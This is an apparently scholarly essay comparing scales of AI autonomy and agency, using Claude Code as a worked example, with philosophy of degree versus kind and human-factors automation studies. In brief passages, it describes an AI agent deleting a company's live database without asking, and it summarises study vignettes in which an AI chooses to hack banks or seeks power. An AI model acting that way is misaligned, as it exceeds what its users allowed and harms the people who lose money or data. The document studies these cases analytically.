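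The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't list the levels. The phrase lets the Act cover both a program that asks for approval before every step and one that hardly ever asks, but gives no way to tell them apart. Most of the Act's duties depend on how risky a system's use is. Zheng and colleagues use almost the same phrase in their definition of agentic AI, and then list specific levels.

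### One product on every scale

Claude Code shows how much the scales disagree. The scores below are rough, unofficial estimates made by applying each scale's published definitions to the product. The middle column assumes that the user approves every action, which is the default. The last column assumes that she has switched to automatic approval but still checks in occasionally.

| Scale | Approves every action | Automatic approval |
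|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for a single action | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Morris and colleagues, ability | At least Emerging AGI | The same |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 2 | 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, generality | 3 | 3 |
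| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A3 or A4 |

The two newest measures of AGI and the Kardashev-style scale are missing because they need test results. The scores for goal complexity and generality repeat those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an older model from the same company, and may be too low.

Switching to automatic approval raises the scores for autonomy and permission but does not change the scores for ability. The effect on efficacy is less clear, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents that act in simulations, through people or on physical objects. A program that deletes a company's live database without asking anyone does real damage but fits none of these cases.

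In the default setting, the user approves every command and can edit the same files as the agent. This makes her much closer to a collaborator, level 2 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, than to their "approver", whom the agent consults only about obstacles and important steps. On the 1978 list the same arrangement is level 5, halfway up, because each level describes how a single action is handled, regardless of how many actions the person has to approve.

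With automatic approval, the program's level in the ExxonMobil scheme depends on what it can damage. A3 still fits if it only changes files in a repository where the user can restore the old version, but it is working at A4 if it can do things that nobody can reverse. Levels on the other autonomy scales in the table don't depend on reversibility, so two installations of Claude Code with identical settings could have the same level on each of those scales and need different safeguards.

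## The case against a single scale

Engineers working on robots and military vehicles saw similar gaps in numbered levels of autonomy more than a decade ago, and some concluded that the levels were the wrong thing to argue about.

### Why some engineers gave up on levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, told the department to abandon its debate over how to define levels of autonomy. Several organisations had proposed sets of levels to guide new designs. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the task force of retired officers, technologists and academics unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems.

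The task force objected mainly to using Sheridan's list for roadmaps. A planner who reads the list as a ladder can make each level a milestone and expect a drone at level 4 this year to reach level 6 in a few years. The task force thought this misread the list because it assumes that a vehicle works at one level and that each level is harder to build than the one below. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers can divide each one differently from minute to minute. For example, a reconnaissance drone might hold its altitude on its own while an operator steers the camera and a program on the ground sorts the pictures, so no single level describes all three functions.

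Much of this criticism applies to misuse of the scales. The 1978 list graded single decisions, and in 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to give each function its own level, which avoids assuming that a machine has one level overall. The objection to treating levels as milestones still stands, because a higher level need not mean better engineering. SAE warns against making the same inference from its driving levels.

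Bradshaw and colleagues object to the scale itself. They say that people mean two things by autonomy: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA allowed. A mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. The driver in Jiangxi made this error by taking both hands off the wheel of a level 2 car.

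ExxonMobil's separate ratings for capability and permission come close to this distinction, but they leave another problem. Bradshaw and colleagues also hold that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. A thermostat runs a living room without help but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on his team for much of what he does. A capability rating therefore means little without a specified task and conditions, which SAE's operational design domain provides for driving.

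Even a machine that is both self-sufficient and self-directed can be hard to work with. David Woods calls such machines "strong silent automation" when they don't show people what they are doing, why, or when they will finish. Levels of autonomy mostly describe whether the person or the machine does the work. Sheridan and Verplank's levels 7 to 9 also grade how much the computer reports, but they cover only what it reports after it has acted.

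Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels of autonomy do not have a consistent order, which is true of Endsley and Kaber's list. They also object that levels give designers too little guidance, though Sheridan never intended his levels to guide design.

### Interdependence instead of levels

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observe that supervisory control, adaptive automation and several other approaches to work shared by people and machines all use levels of autonomy to decide who does what. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning the ways people and machines on the same job depend on each other.

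In the form that Johnson and others later developed, the designer breaks the job into small steps. For each step she asks who could do it alone, who could help, and whether the help is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable. She then works out what each party must see of the other's state, what it must predict about the other's next move, and what it must be able to direct the other to do. The answers become requirements for the software. In 2017 Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed replacing levels with this kind of analysis, in an article subtitled *From Levels of Automation to Interdependencies*.

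The level of autonomy given to TCAS describes only the pilots and the machine, so it leaves out the controller's part in the collision over Überlingen. He did not know that TCAS had instructed one crew to climb, and he repeated his instruction to descend. An analysis of who depended on whom would have had to include him, because that crew was receiving instructions from both him and TCAS.

The method's drawback is that it produces a long table for a single job, which buyers and regulators can't use to compare products at a glance. Designers may therefore do better to analyze interdependence, though other people still want levels.

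Some researchers also hoped that levels would predict how well people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber in a later exchange, doubt that the necessary data exist. In 1951 Fitts called for a research programme to produce such data. In 1985 Price still found that methods for dividing work between people and machines relied on large amounts of performance data, which would need adjusting for each new design. However, in 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and people coped worse with failures. A ranking by degree of automation can therefore predict the direction of an effect, though hardly its size in a particular cockpit.

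### Crook's eight dimensions

Bradshaw and colleagues divided autonomy into two parts, and Crook divided agency into eight. He surveyed what philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers have counted as part of agency, merged overlapping terms and tried to keep the smallest set that still captured the differences between systems. He then scored a video recommender against this set. The recommender learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, in this case the time people spend watching.

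| Dimension | What it means | Score | Crook's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular results in varied conditions | High | Training fits all its actions to one objective |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High | Developers train the whole network at once |
| Learning | Changing with experience | Fairly high | It finds long-term strategies, but needs more data than animals do and can't transfer what it learns to other tasks |
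| Flexibility | Fitting behaviour to the context | Moderate to high | It tailors choices from a huge, changing catalogue, but can't add new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without a prompt | Low to moderate | It works unsupervised, but only when a user prompts it |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | It plans sequences of videos, but has no lasting memory |
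| Reflexivity | Reflecting on its own goals and reasons | Very low | It has no mechanism for this |
| Embodiment | Having a body in an environment | Very low | It has no body to move and doesn't maintain itself |

Crook uses "autonomy" in a narrower sense than the engineers' scales do. If autonomy means running without a person's involvement, the recommender is highly autonomous, because nobody approves its choices. Crook rates it lower because it waits for a user to open the site. The same program can therefore be near the top of one autonomy scale and near the bottom of another, even when everyone agrees about what it does.

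He wants the profile to explain a type of harm. People recognise an agent mainly by its body, self-propelled movement, pursuit of goals and persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling stray dog slows down and may change her route. But some of the traits that make an agent hard to deal with are ones she can't see, such as how quickly it learns and how flexibly it adapts. A recommender has many of these hidden traits and few of the visible ones, so people don't become wary of it. If its objective conflicts with what they want on reflection, such as an early night, they may lose out without noticing that anything was working against them.

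Crook applies this to people who spend more time on video sites than they would like. One study he cites found that recommender systems significantly increased excessive use. He claims that people would resist better if they recognised the system as an agent, but he has only indirect evidence for this, from experiments in which describing a system differently changed how people responded to it. He calls this claim the most contentious part of his argument and asks for further experiments. If they support him, a law could require companies to tell users that the system is partly agent-like.

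Other theorists choose different dimensions. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Planning overlaps with Crook's temporal coherence, and acting for reasons is similar to reflexivity but less demanding. Dung doesn't treat embodiment or learning as separate dimensions. Crook omits the size of a system's effects, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include, so a recommender with a billion users could have the same profile on his scheme as a copy running on a student's laptop. Crook expects other lists to reveal the same mismatch between visible and hidden agency, which is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

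### Why profiles cannot be put in order

One profile clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. In that order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, 3, 4, 3 and ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2, 2, 3, 3, so Claude ranks higher. Waymo's car scores 4, 4, 4, 2, which is higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so neither outranks the other. With AlphaGo, the fourth system, there are six possible pairs, and only three have a clear ranking.

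With more dimensions, one system is less likely to lead another on all of them. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two systems would lead on all four dimensions one time in eight, and on all eight of Crook's one time in 128. Real scores are probably related to some extent, so such leads would be less rare than this.

Adding the scores produces a ranking that depends on how much weight each dimension gets. With equal weights, the car scores 14 and Claude 13. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. The sums also assume that every step is worth the same amount, which an ordinal scale doesn't establish.

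The best defence of single scales is that a particular purpose can justify the weights. A driver can learn from an SAE level whether she must watch the road, and for that she doesn't need to know how well the car plans or how many kinds of job it can do. Feng and colleagues' levels likewise summarise what a user has to do. Such summaries mislead when people treat them as measurements of the machine itself, for instance by concluding that a level 4 airport shuttle is more of an agent than a level 2 car.

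### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle think profiles repeat the mistake of ladders, because both treat agency as something inside the individual system. They draw on the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity and that researchers should study how people in a particular time and place interpret actions. Some languages give direct evidence of these interpretations. Samoan grammar, for example, marks a boy who throws a rock differently from a boy who falls, which can show an anthropologist whom speakers see as having acted.

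Timaite and Castelle also borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability depends on other people, who praise or blame the agent and treat it as having rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle applied the scheme to six definitions of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s. All six included control and design, but five left out accountability. The exception was Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition, in which agents could owe each other favours.

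This is why they reject talk of "increasing agency". Something is an agent only if others hold it answerable, and that depends on them and the circumstances as well as on the system. Developers therefore can't make a model more of an agent just by giving it more tools.

Timaite and Castelle's argument shows less than they claim. It shows that developers cannot raise a system's agency by themselves, but not that its agency cannot rise. They say that people increasingly ascribe agency to language models, and note that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. On their theory, it seems reasonable to say that a car gains agency when the state permits it to do more. Their theory does rule out judging a model's agency from laboratory tests alone.

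They offer some good questions for anyone who calls a product an agent. Would a user blame it for a failure, even though blame would change nothing because today's models don't keep learning after release? Would she give it a present and expect one in return? They think the product isn't an agent in the sense that matters socially if these ideas seem absurd. They also fear that legal personhood for AI products would let companies escape liability, which they call "agency washing", but they think such personhood is unlikely soon.

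### Whom people blame when an AI hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how British and American participants divide blame. Participants read a story in which someone hacks bank accounts and other people lose money. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss and how much blame it deserved, and answered other questions.

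The second study had three versions of the story, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado call this the AI's agency, but they changed only its autonomy and kept its other abilities the same.

| Version | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium: the user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
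| High: the AI decides to seek power and hacks banks to get money for it | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The AI's scores rose when it chose the criminal method, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. The difference in causal scores between the medium and high versions was not statistically significant, though each version had only a little over 50 readers, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, readers' scores did not rise in even steps with autonomy. Oddly, the user in the high version received about half the maximum blame score, although the AI had formed the whole plan itself.

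In the third study, the AI gave the orders and a person did the hacking. When the order spelled out the crime, the person who carried it out got a blame score of 87, compared with 47 for the AI that carried out the same order in the second study. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers thought a person was freer to refuse than an AI.

These results partly support Timaite and Castelle, because the same act drew very different amounts of blame depending on who performed it. But they also count against a purely social view, because readers from the same population gave different scores when only the division of decisions changed. Their judgements evidently depended on something about the arrangement between user and machine.

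The fourth study, which bears on the worry about companies, added a developer who had either discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, or skipped the tests. Readers gave the developer a large causal role in both cases. When the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the developer about as highly as the AI. Adding the developer lowered the user's scores and left the AI's roughly unchanged. So these readers didn't let the company off even when its product had acted on its own. This was an easy test, however, because the developer was plainly careless in both stories. A company hoping to shift blame would claim to have tested its product properly, and no story included such a company.

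In the fifth study, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. In the medium version, the user's causal score was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, although the user did the same thing in both cases. How a company describes its product's structure could therefore affect how people assign responsibility, even if nothing else changes.

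The five studies, run in two countries, all asked people for their opinions on a fictional bank theft. Courts apply legal rules as well as common sense, so the scores don't predict verdicts.

### Minimal agency with many dimensions

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, share Timaite and Castelle's suspicion of companies but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They expect firms to build products that seem increasingly human, which makes people's untrained sense of who is an agent unreliable. Ethicists therefore need an account of what the system itself can do.

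Symons and Abumusab also reject what they call threshold accounts, which set one demanding test and deny agency to everything that fails it. One account they discuss, Kenneth Himma's, requires consciousness, and others require intentions and reasons. Margaryan's four conditions would be another example. Besides the familiar objection that such tests exclude infants and animals, Symons and Abumusab argue that the tests stop people from asking useful questions about machines.

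They adopt three conditions from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues instead of a high threshold. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, must itself produce activity that adjusts its relation to them, and must regulate that activity by some norm. A gliding bird qualifies because it alters its path, but a cloud does not, because its motion depends entirely on physical forces acting on and within it. They argue that a chatbot qualifies in conversation because it is a distinguishable partner, shapes the exchange according to its own constraints, and follows rules, such as the 23 that Google DeepMind gave its chatbot Sparrow.

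Above this minimum, agency varies in both degree and kind. A Tesla on Autopilot may have considerable agency in steering along a motorway, less in a busy city centre, and almost none in social matters, such as how to let an ambulance pass. Pedestrians in Lisbon may expect a car to mount the pavement to make way, while the same move could alarm people in San Francisco.

Symons and Abumusab think that anyone assigning responsibility needs these distinctions. Anti-lock brakes adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than a driver can notice, so nobody can hold her responsible for any one adjustment. After a crash on Autopilot, investigators have to establish which decisions the car made before they can judge the driver or the developer. This is a strong reply to the claim that agency is only a matter of attribution, because people need some basis for the attribution. Timaite and Castelle answer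 that Symons and Abumusab still treat agency as something an individual has. They are right, but a record of which party made which decision is useful whether or not anyone calls it a record of agency.

Symons and Abumusab's own position has a different weakness. The three conditions also set a threshold, though a low one, and whether a chatbot meets it depends on what counts as a norm. Sparrow's rules came from its developers, but Barandiaran and colleagues had in mind something closer to a living cell, which regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep it alive. A chatbot that only answers messages does nothing to keep itself running, so it would fail on that stricter reading.

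## Whether a continuum rules out a difference in kind

Symons and Abumusab hold that agency can vary in both degree and kind. According to the argument from the continuum, agency varies only in degree, because a shared scale of autonomy rules out any categorical break between AI and older machines. Philosophers have known since antiquity that reasoning by small steps can lead from true statements to absurd ones.

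### The heap

One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and neither do two or three. Someone who keeps reasoning this way, one grain at a time, will conclude that a million grains don't make a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after *soros*, the Greek word for heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the reasoning also works backwards. If a million grains make a heap and taking one away never makes a difference, then a single grain is a heap too.

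A similar series exists for autonomy. Suppose a developer sets a programming agent to ask for approval after every action, the next version after every second action, and so on, up to a version that takes 10,000 actions before anyone looks. The last version is less closely supervised than the first, because the first user can stop the agent right after a bad command, while the last user may not find out until thousands of actions later. Yet nobody would say that the step from 500 unchecked actions to 501 turned a closely supervised program into an unsupervised one, and the logic of the heap would wrongly conclude from this that the last version is as closely supervised as the first.

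The paradox requires an ordered series in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that applies at one end but not at the other. The approval series meets these conditions, but the engineers' published scales mostly lack the small steps. To argue from Sheridan and Verplank's list that there is no break anywhere, one must first fill in the gaps between its levels, such as the one between asking for approval and allowing a veto.

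Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the paradox, but few accept its conclusion. Asgeirsson writes in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that most reject the idea that one small step never matters. Some of them, such as Timothy Williamson, think that a particular grain makes the difference and that nobody can know which. Others think that some piles are borderline cases, and that a sentence about heaps is true only if it stays true wherever one draws the line among them. On both accounts, a million grains are clearly a heap. Borderline cases are therefore no reason to doubt that the first and last versions of the programming agent are very different to supervise.

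A person can also escape the paradox by rejecting its first premise. Asgeirsson discusses this move in connection with slippery slopes, where someone rejects a small thing on the grounds that if it is permissible, a shocking thing is too. He points out that, as a general way out of the paradox, this would leave the word "permissible" with nothing to apply to. The same would happen to "tool" if people stopped calling a hammer a tool because a long series of small improvements connects it to an AI agent.

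In his view, a respectable slippery-slope argument depends on evidence about what people will probably do next. "A firm that stops checking every action will soon stop checking any" is a claim of this type. It could be true, and records of how firms behave would be a better test of it than logic.

The heap example shows that a series of small steps can have very different ends, but not that the ends differ in kind, because a heap and a grain differ only in how much wheat there is. Harari needs a stronger argument to support the claim that AI is an agent, not a tool.

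### Adler's distinctions

The philosopher Mortimer Adler asked in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967) whether human beings differ from other animals in degree or in kind. He restated the distinction in a later chapter, reprinted as Adler's *Intellect* (2020). Two runways differ in degree if one is longer. Vertebrates and invertebrates differ in kind because only vertebrates have a backbone. Two things differ in kind if one has even a single property of this sort that the other lacks, though they can still differ in degree in many other ways.

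The argument from the continuum fails because two things can differ by degree in one respect and in kind in another. We can rank an earthworm and a horse by length, but only the horse has a backbone. Likewise, even if a thermostat and an AI system differ only by degree in autonomy, the AI system may still have something the thermostat lacks.

Adler then divided differences in kind by their origin. Economos's *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), a paper by a researcher at the RAND Corporation, quotes Adler's definition of a superficial difference in kind, which rests on a "critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". His example was ice, water and steam. People can walk on ice and swim in water, yet the molecules are the same and differ only in how they move. Such a difference can still be important, since "superficial" describes only its origin.

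A difference in kind is radical if no underlying difference in degree can adequately explain it. Adler believed that human beings differ radically from other animals. He declined to give another example from nature because he was fairly confident that someone would find a difference in degree underlying any he chose.

He also allowed for merely apparent differences in kind, which arise when the gap in degree is large and nobody has come across anything in between, although something in between is possible. If the only machines in the world were thermostats and fully independent AI systems, people would probably take them for two kinds of thing. Graded scales help prevent this mistake by drawing attention to the machines in the middle, such as adaptive cruise controls and programs that request approval before acting.

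Economos admired the book but thought the distinction weaker than it looks. On Adler's definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, so differences in kind can be trivial. There would even be radical differences between any two objects if the definition were taken literally, since neither can have the other's position in space and time. She thought restricting which properties count would probably solve this. Another problem is that some differences depend on how people define their terms. A volume of gas has a temperature and a single molecule doesn't, but physicists don't define temperature for single molecules, so it isn't obvious that the molecule lacks anything.

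Her objections apply to machines as well. A printer has ink and a telephone doesn't, but nobody concludes from this that printing changed the relation between people and technology. So Harari has to name a property that matters, and he does, since deciding and inventing matter a great deal. Whether older machines lack it is partly a question of definition. A thermostat cannot recognise that a situation is beyond its competence, and one could say either that it lacks an ability or that the question makes no sense for thermostats.

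### Which difference the agent claim needs

Harari's claim that AI decides and invents by itself implies a difference in kind, since a knife or a bomb does neither to any degree. But the difference does not have to be radical. If AI systems decide for themselves only because developers gave them more computing power and training data than earlier programs had, the difference would be superficial in Adler's sense. Harari's warning would still apply, because it is about what AI does once it can decide.

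Gradual improvement could produce such a threshold. In a job of 100 steps where any uncorrected mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never succeeds. At 99% it succeeds in about 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 90%. The reliability of each step improves smoothly, but the agent goes from useless to something its owner might leave unsupervised overnight. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the actual figures would differ.

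Critics might call this a large difference in degree, since 37% and 90% are points on one scale. Adler's definition supports that view of the success rate itself. A difference in kind would require something that appears only above a certain rate, such as owners no longer supervising at all.

The strictest version of the tool view, that no machine could ever be an agent, needs a stronger claim than Harari's. It requires a radical difference between people and machines, one that no amount of improvement would close. Margaryan does not have to go that far, since she says only that machines "currently" lack the features of agency. Adler did argue for a radical difference. He reasoned that people can think of dogs in general, whereas everything physical is a particular thing, so a physical organ such as the brain cannot by itself produce that thought. Economos replied that a man can think about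 all dogs by means of one particular state of his brain, just as he can utter a general word by making one particular sound.

Adler accepted that an experiment could prove him wrong. In an August 1967 lecture with the same title as his book, reprinted as Adler's *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007), he took up a challenge from Descartes, who had said he would accept that matter can think if a machine could converse as flexibly as a person. Alan Turing had since turned this into a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. Adler said that if interrogators could only guess which was which, that would be decisive evidence that matter can think, and people would differ from the rest of nature only superficially. If machines failed repeatedly, a radical difference would only become more probable. He expected an answer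 within 50 to 150 years.

Language models now hold conversations on almost any subject, so Adler's test is no longer hypothetical. He did not say how long the interrogator should have, though a judge with five minutes is much easier to fool than an expert with a week. Passing the test would also establish less about agency than about thought. Adler held that moral responsibility requires free choice and that a wholly material being cannot have it. If a machine passed, he would have had to conclude that people lack free choice too, so he could not have used the result to call the machine a responsible agent.

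### Where the machine picks the action

A superficial difference in kind needs a real threshold. The most promising candidate is the point where a machine goes from analysing a situation for a person to choosing what to do about it. In medicine, for example, one program might combine a patient's symptoms into a diagnosis, and another might also select the treatment.

Onnasch and colleagues looked for effects of this step in their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that more automation helps people until it fails. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more of a function, or if it took over a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out an action. They also ranked the conditions by their results, treating them as tied if the difference was not statistically significant.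 Then they measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
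| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance on a second task after it failed | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Six of the experiments compared conditions on either side of the line between analysing information and selecting an action. In these, the average tau rose to +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and fell to −0.90 for performance by hand after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that automation is most likely to do harm when it crosses this line. Their explanation is that choosing actions helps people understand the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

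This looks like the threshold Adler's definition requires, but the evidence is limited. Only two of the six experiments measured how well people did the main task by hand after a failure, so the figure of −0.90 is roughly the average of −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and colleagues also drew the line after seeing the data. They had tested other factors too, such as the participants' experience and the number of tasks they did at once, and none made a difference.

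Tau cannot show a threshold, because it measures how consistently performance falls as automation rises, not how far it falls. An experiment can score −1 whether performance drops a little at every step or collapses at a single step. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that their ranks do not determine the shape of the relationship. They also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so performance may decline across the whole range but more steeply in one part of it.

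The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and Air Force personnel new to the task in another. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the predictions with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The operators ran test procedures either without help from a computerised system or with its help at one of three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that more automation made operators worse at handling failures, and by their measure it improved situation awareness.

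Most of the researchers behind the meta-analysis replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. ("DOA" is degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder.) Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the failures in the simulator were valves that didn't close, while the assisting system kept working. A better assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also said that the study had eight crews per condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and that its awareness test covered which readings mattered but not their current values. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and said the strength of the effect there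 was an open question.

The critics Jamieson and Skraaning themselves accept a difference in kind between simple and complex technologies. They share this view with the sociologist Charles Perrow, and it is why they doubt that experiments on simple systems can predict performance in complex ones. On this view, a continuum of complexity also has a break in it, though in a different place, and a system's behaviour becomes unpredictable beyond it.

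Even if later experiments confirm the threshold at action selection, it will be a threshold in how people perform. The diagnosis program and the treatment program could be nearly identical inside, with the treatment program showing one extra line on the screen. The change would be in the doctor, who would no longer work out the treatment herself. Such a finding would support Harari's argument about power, which concerns people who stop making decisions, but not his claim that AI is a new sort of thing.

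### Lines that people draw

The boundary between SAE levels 2 and 3 is a threshold in a different sense, because a standards body put it there. It does correspond to a change in what the driver can do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of experiments, concludes that highly automated driving is "markedly different" from driving with adaptive cruise control, because the driver of a highly automated car can turn to other tasks. Adaptive cruise control is level 1, so the comparison skips level 2 and can't show that the change happens exactly at SAE's boundary.

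In the same review, drivers who did other things at the wheel were less aware of the traffic with either kind of automation than when driving by hand. This suggests that drivers lose awareness because they look away, and that the level of automation matters because it affects whether they do. At level 2 the evidence on this is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe some studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more often while the system was on, and a wider literature that disagrees about how partial automation affects drivers. Some drivers probably stop paying attention to the road before the standard allows it.

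One could argue that the thresholds between levels of driving automation are only conventions. Manufacturers assign the levels, and the same car could move from level 3 to level 2 if its maker told drivers to keep watching the road. On this view, a threshold in a standard is no more evidence of a difference in kind than a speed limit of 70 miles an hour is evidence that cars change in kind at that speed.

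The objection is right that the exact position of the line is a convention, but a convention can still mark a real difference. In most countries a person becomes an adult at midnight on a particular birthday. She is no different a minute later, but adults differ from small children in ways that don't depend on the law. Asgeirsson reports an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott in which a law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time" and a row of otherwise identical defendants have each waited one day longer than the last. Somewhere in the row a court will try one defendant and release the next, although a single day cannot justify the difference. A fixed number of days would make the law predictable, but Endicott argues that it could also make the law arbitrary in another way, if the number doesn't fit the reasons for having the law. A sharp line in law is therefore poor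 evidence either way about whether the cases on each side differ in kind.

Conventions can also create the difference they describe. A driver whose manual says she may read will probably read, and after an hour she will know less about the traffic than the driver of an identical car whose manual forbids reading.

### What the continuum refutes, and what would decide the rest

Something can vary by degrees and still have a break, as when steadily cooling water turns to ice. The continuum does count against a line that divides all machines into those that are wholly tools and those that are wholly agents. A program that asks for approval after every forty actions is a borderline case, and there may be no fact about which side it belongs on. Harari's slogan that AI is "not a tool" but "an agent" is too sharp for such programs. He could still make the weaker claim that enough added independence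 eventually amounts to a change in kind. But he has to show that a threshold exists, because a large difference in degree could just as well be what Adler calls a merely apparent difference in kind.

It is sometimes possible to get from one side of a real threshold to the other without crossing it. At ordinary pressure, water boils at a definite temperature. But above about 374 degrees Celsius and 218 atmospheres, liquid and vapour are no longer distinct, and an engineer can turn liquid water into vapour without boiling it by taking it through those conditions. People can also hand over control to an AI agent in two ways. A user who switches the agent to automatic approval crosses a threshold at a particular moment. Another user who clicks "yes" with a little less attention every week ends up giving the agent much the same control, but nobody could say when the change happened.

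Experiments could distinguish a threshold from a gradual change. Researchers could give many people the same agent and the same job, vary the number of unchecked actions in small steps, plant errors, and record how many the users catch and how much damage the errors do before they are caught. A steady decline in the share caught would mean a difference in degree. A sudden drop at about the same point in several different jobs would be good evidence of a threshold. The result could depend on the measure, since a pass mark can make gradual improvement look abrupt, as in the job of 100 steps.

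A further experiment could separate the effect of conventions from other effects. Researchers would give two groups of drivers identical cars, tell one group to watch the road and the other that they need not, and then repeat this with a more capable car. If the drivers' behaviour follows the instructions, the rule is causing the difference. If they stop watching the road in the more capable car whatever they were told, a standards body could move its line without changing much.

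Harari's claim requires that a machine has gained a property that simpler machines lack, and neither experiment would show whether one has. To find out, researchers would have to test the systems themselves for particular abilities, such as recognising that a task is beyond them, and check whether simpler systems have each ability weakly or not at all. If an ability is absent in simpler systems and appears once developers have scaled them up far enough, the difference is one of kind, but superficial. As Adler argued about Turing's game, evidence for a radical difference between people and machines could only accumulate slowly, because each machine without the ability leaves open that the next one will have it, and a single machine with the ability would refute the claim.

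## Whether machines before AI already decided on their own

Harari's claim that AI is "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" is partly about the past, so it can be checked against older machines, though the result depends on what counts as deciding. By the engineers' standard of 1978, the claim is false if an earlier machine settled a question that a person would otherwise have settled, and acted on the answer before anyone approved it.

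### Six older machines

All six machines below did this, and none of them learned its rules from data.

| Machine | Date | What it selected without a person | Who set its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1886, when Albert Butz patented a regulator for coal furnaces | When to open the furnace's air damper | The householder, by choosing a temperature |
| Homing torpedo | 1943, when the German navy first used its T5 | Which ship's noise to steer towards | The submarine commander, who chose when and where to fire |
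| Aircraft autoland | 1965, on a Trident airliner landing at Heathrow | When to raise the nose and reduce power for touchdown | The crew, who chose the runway |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun, automatic mode | 1980, on the US aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* | Which incoming object to shoot, and when to fire | The navy, which defined a threat, and the crew, who switched the mode on |
| Driverless metro | 1983, in Lille | When to start, brake and open the doors | The operating company, through its timetable |
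| Share-order router | 2012, at the trading firm Knight Capital | How to split up an order, and when and where to send the parts | The customers who placed the orders |

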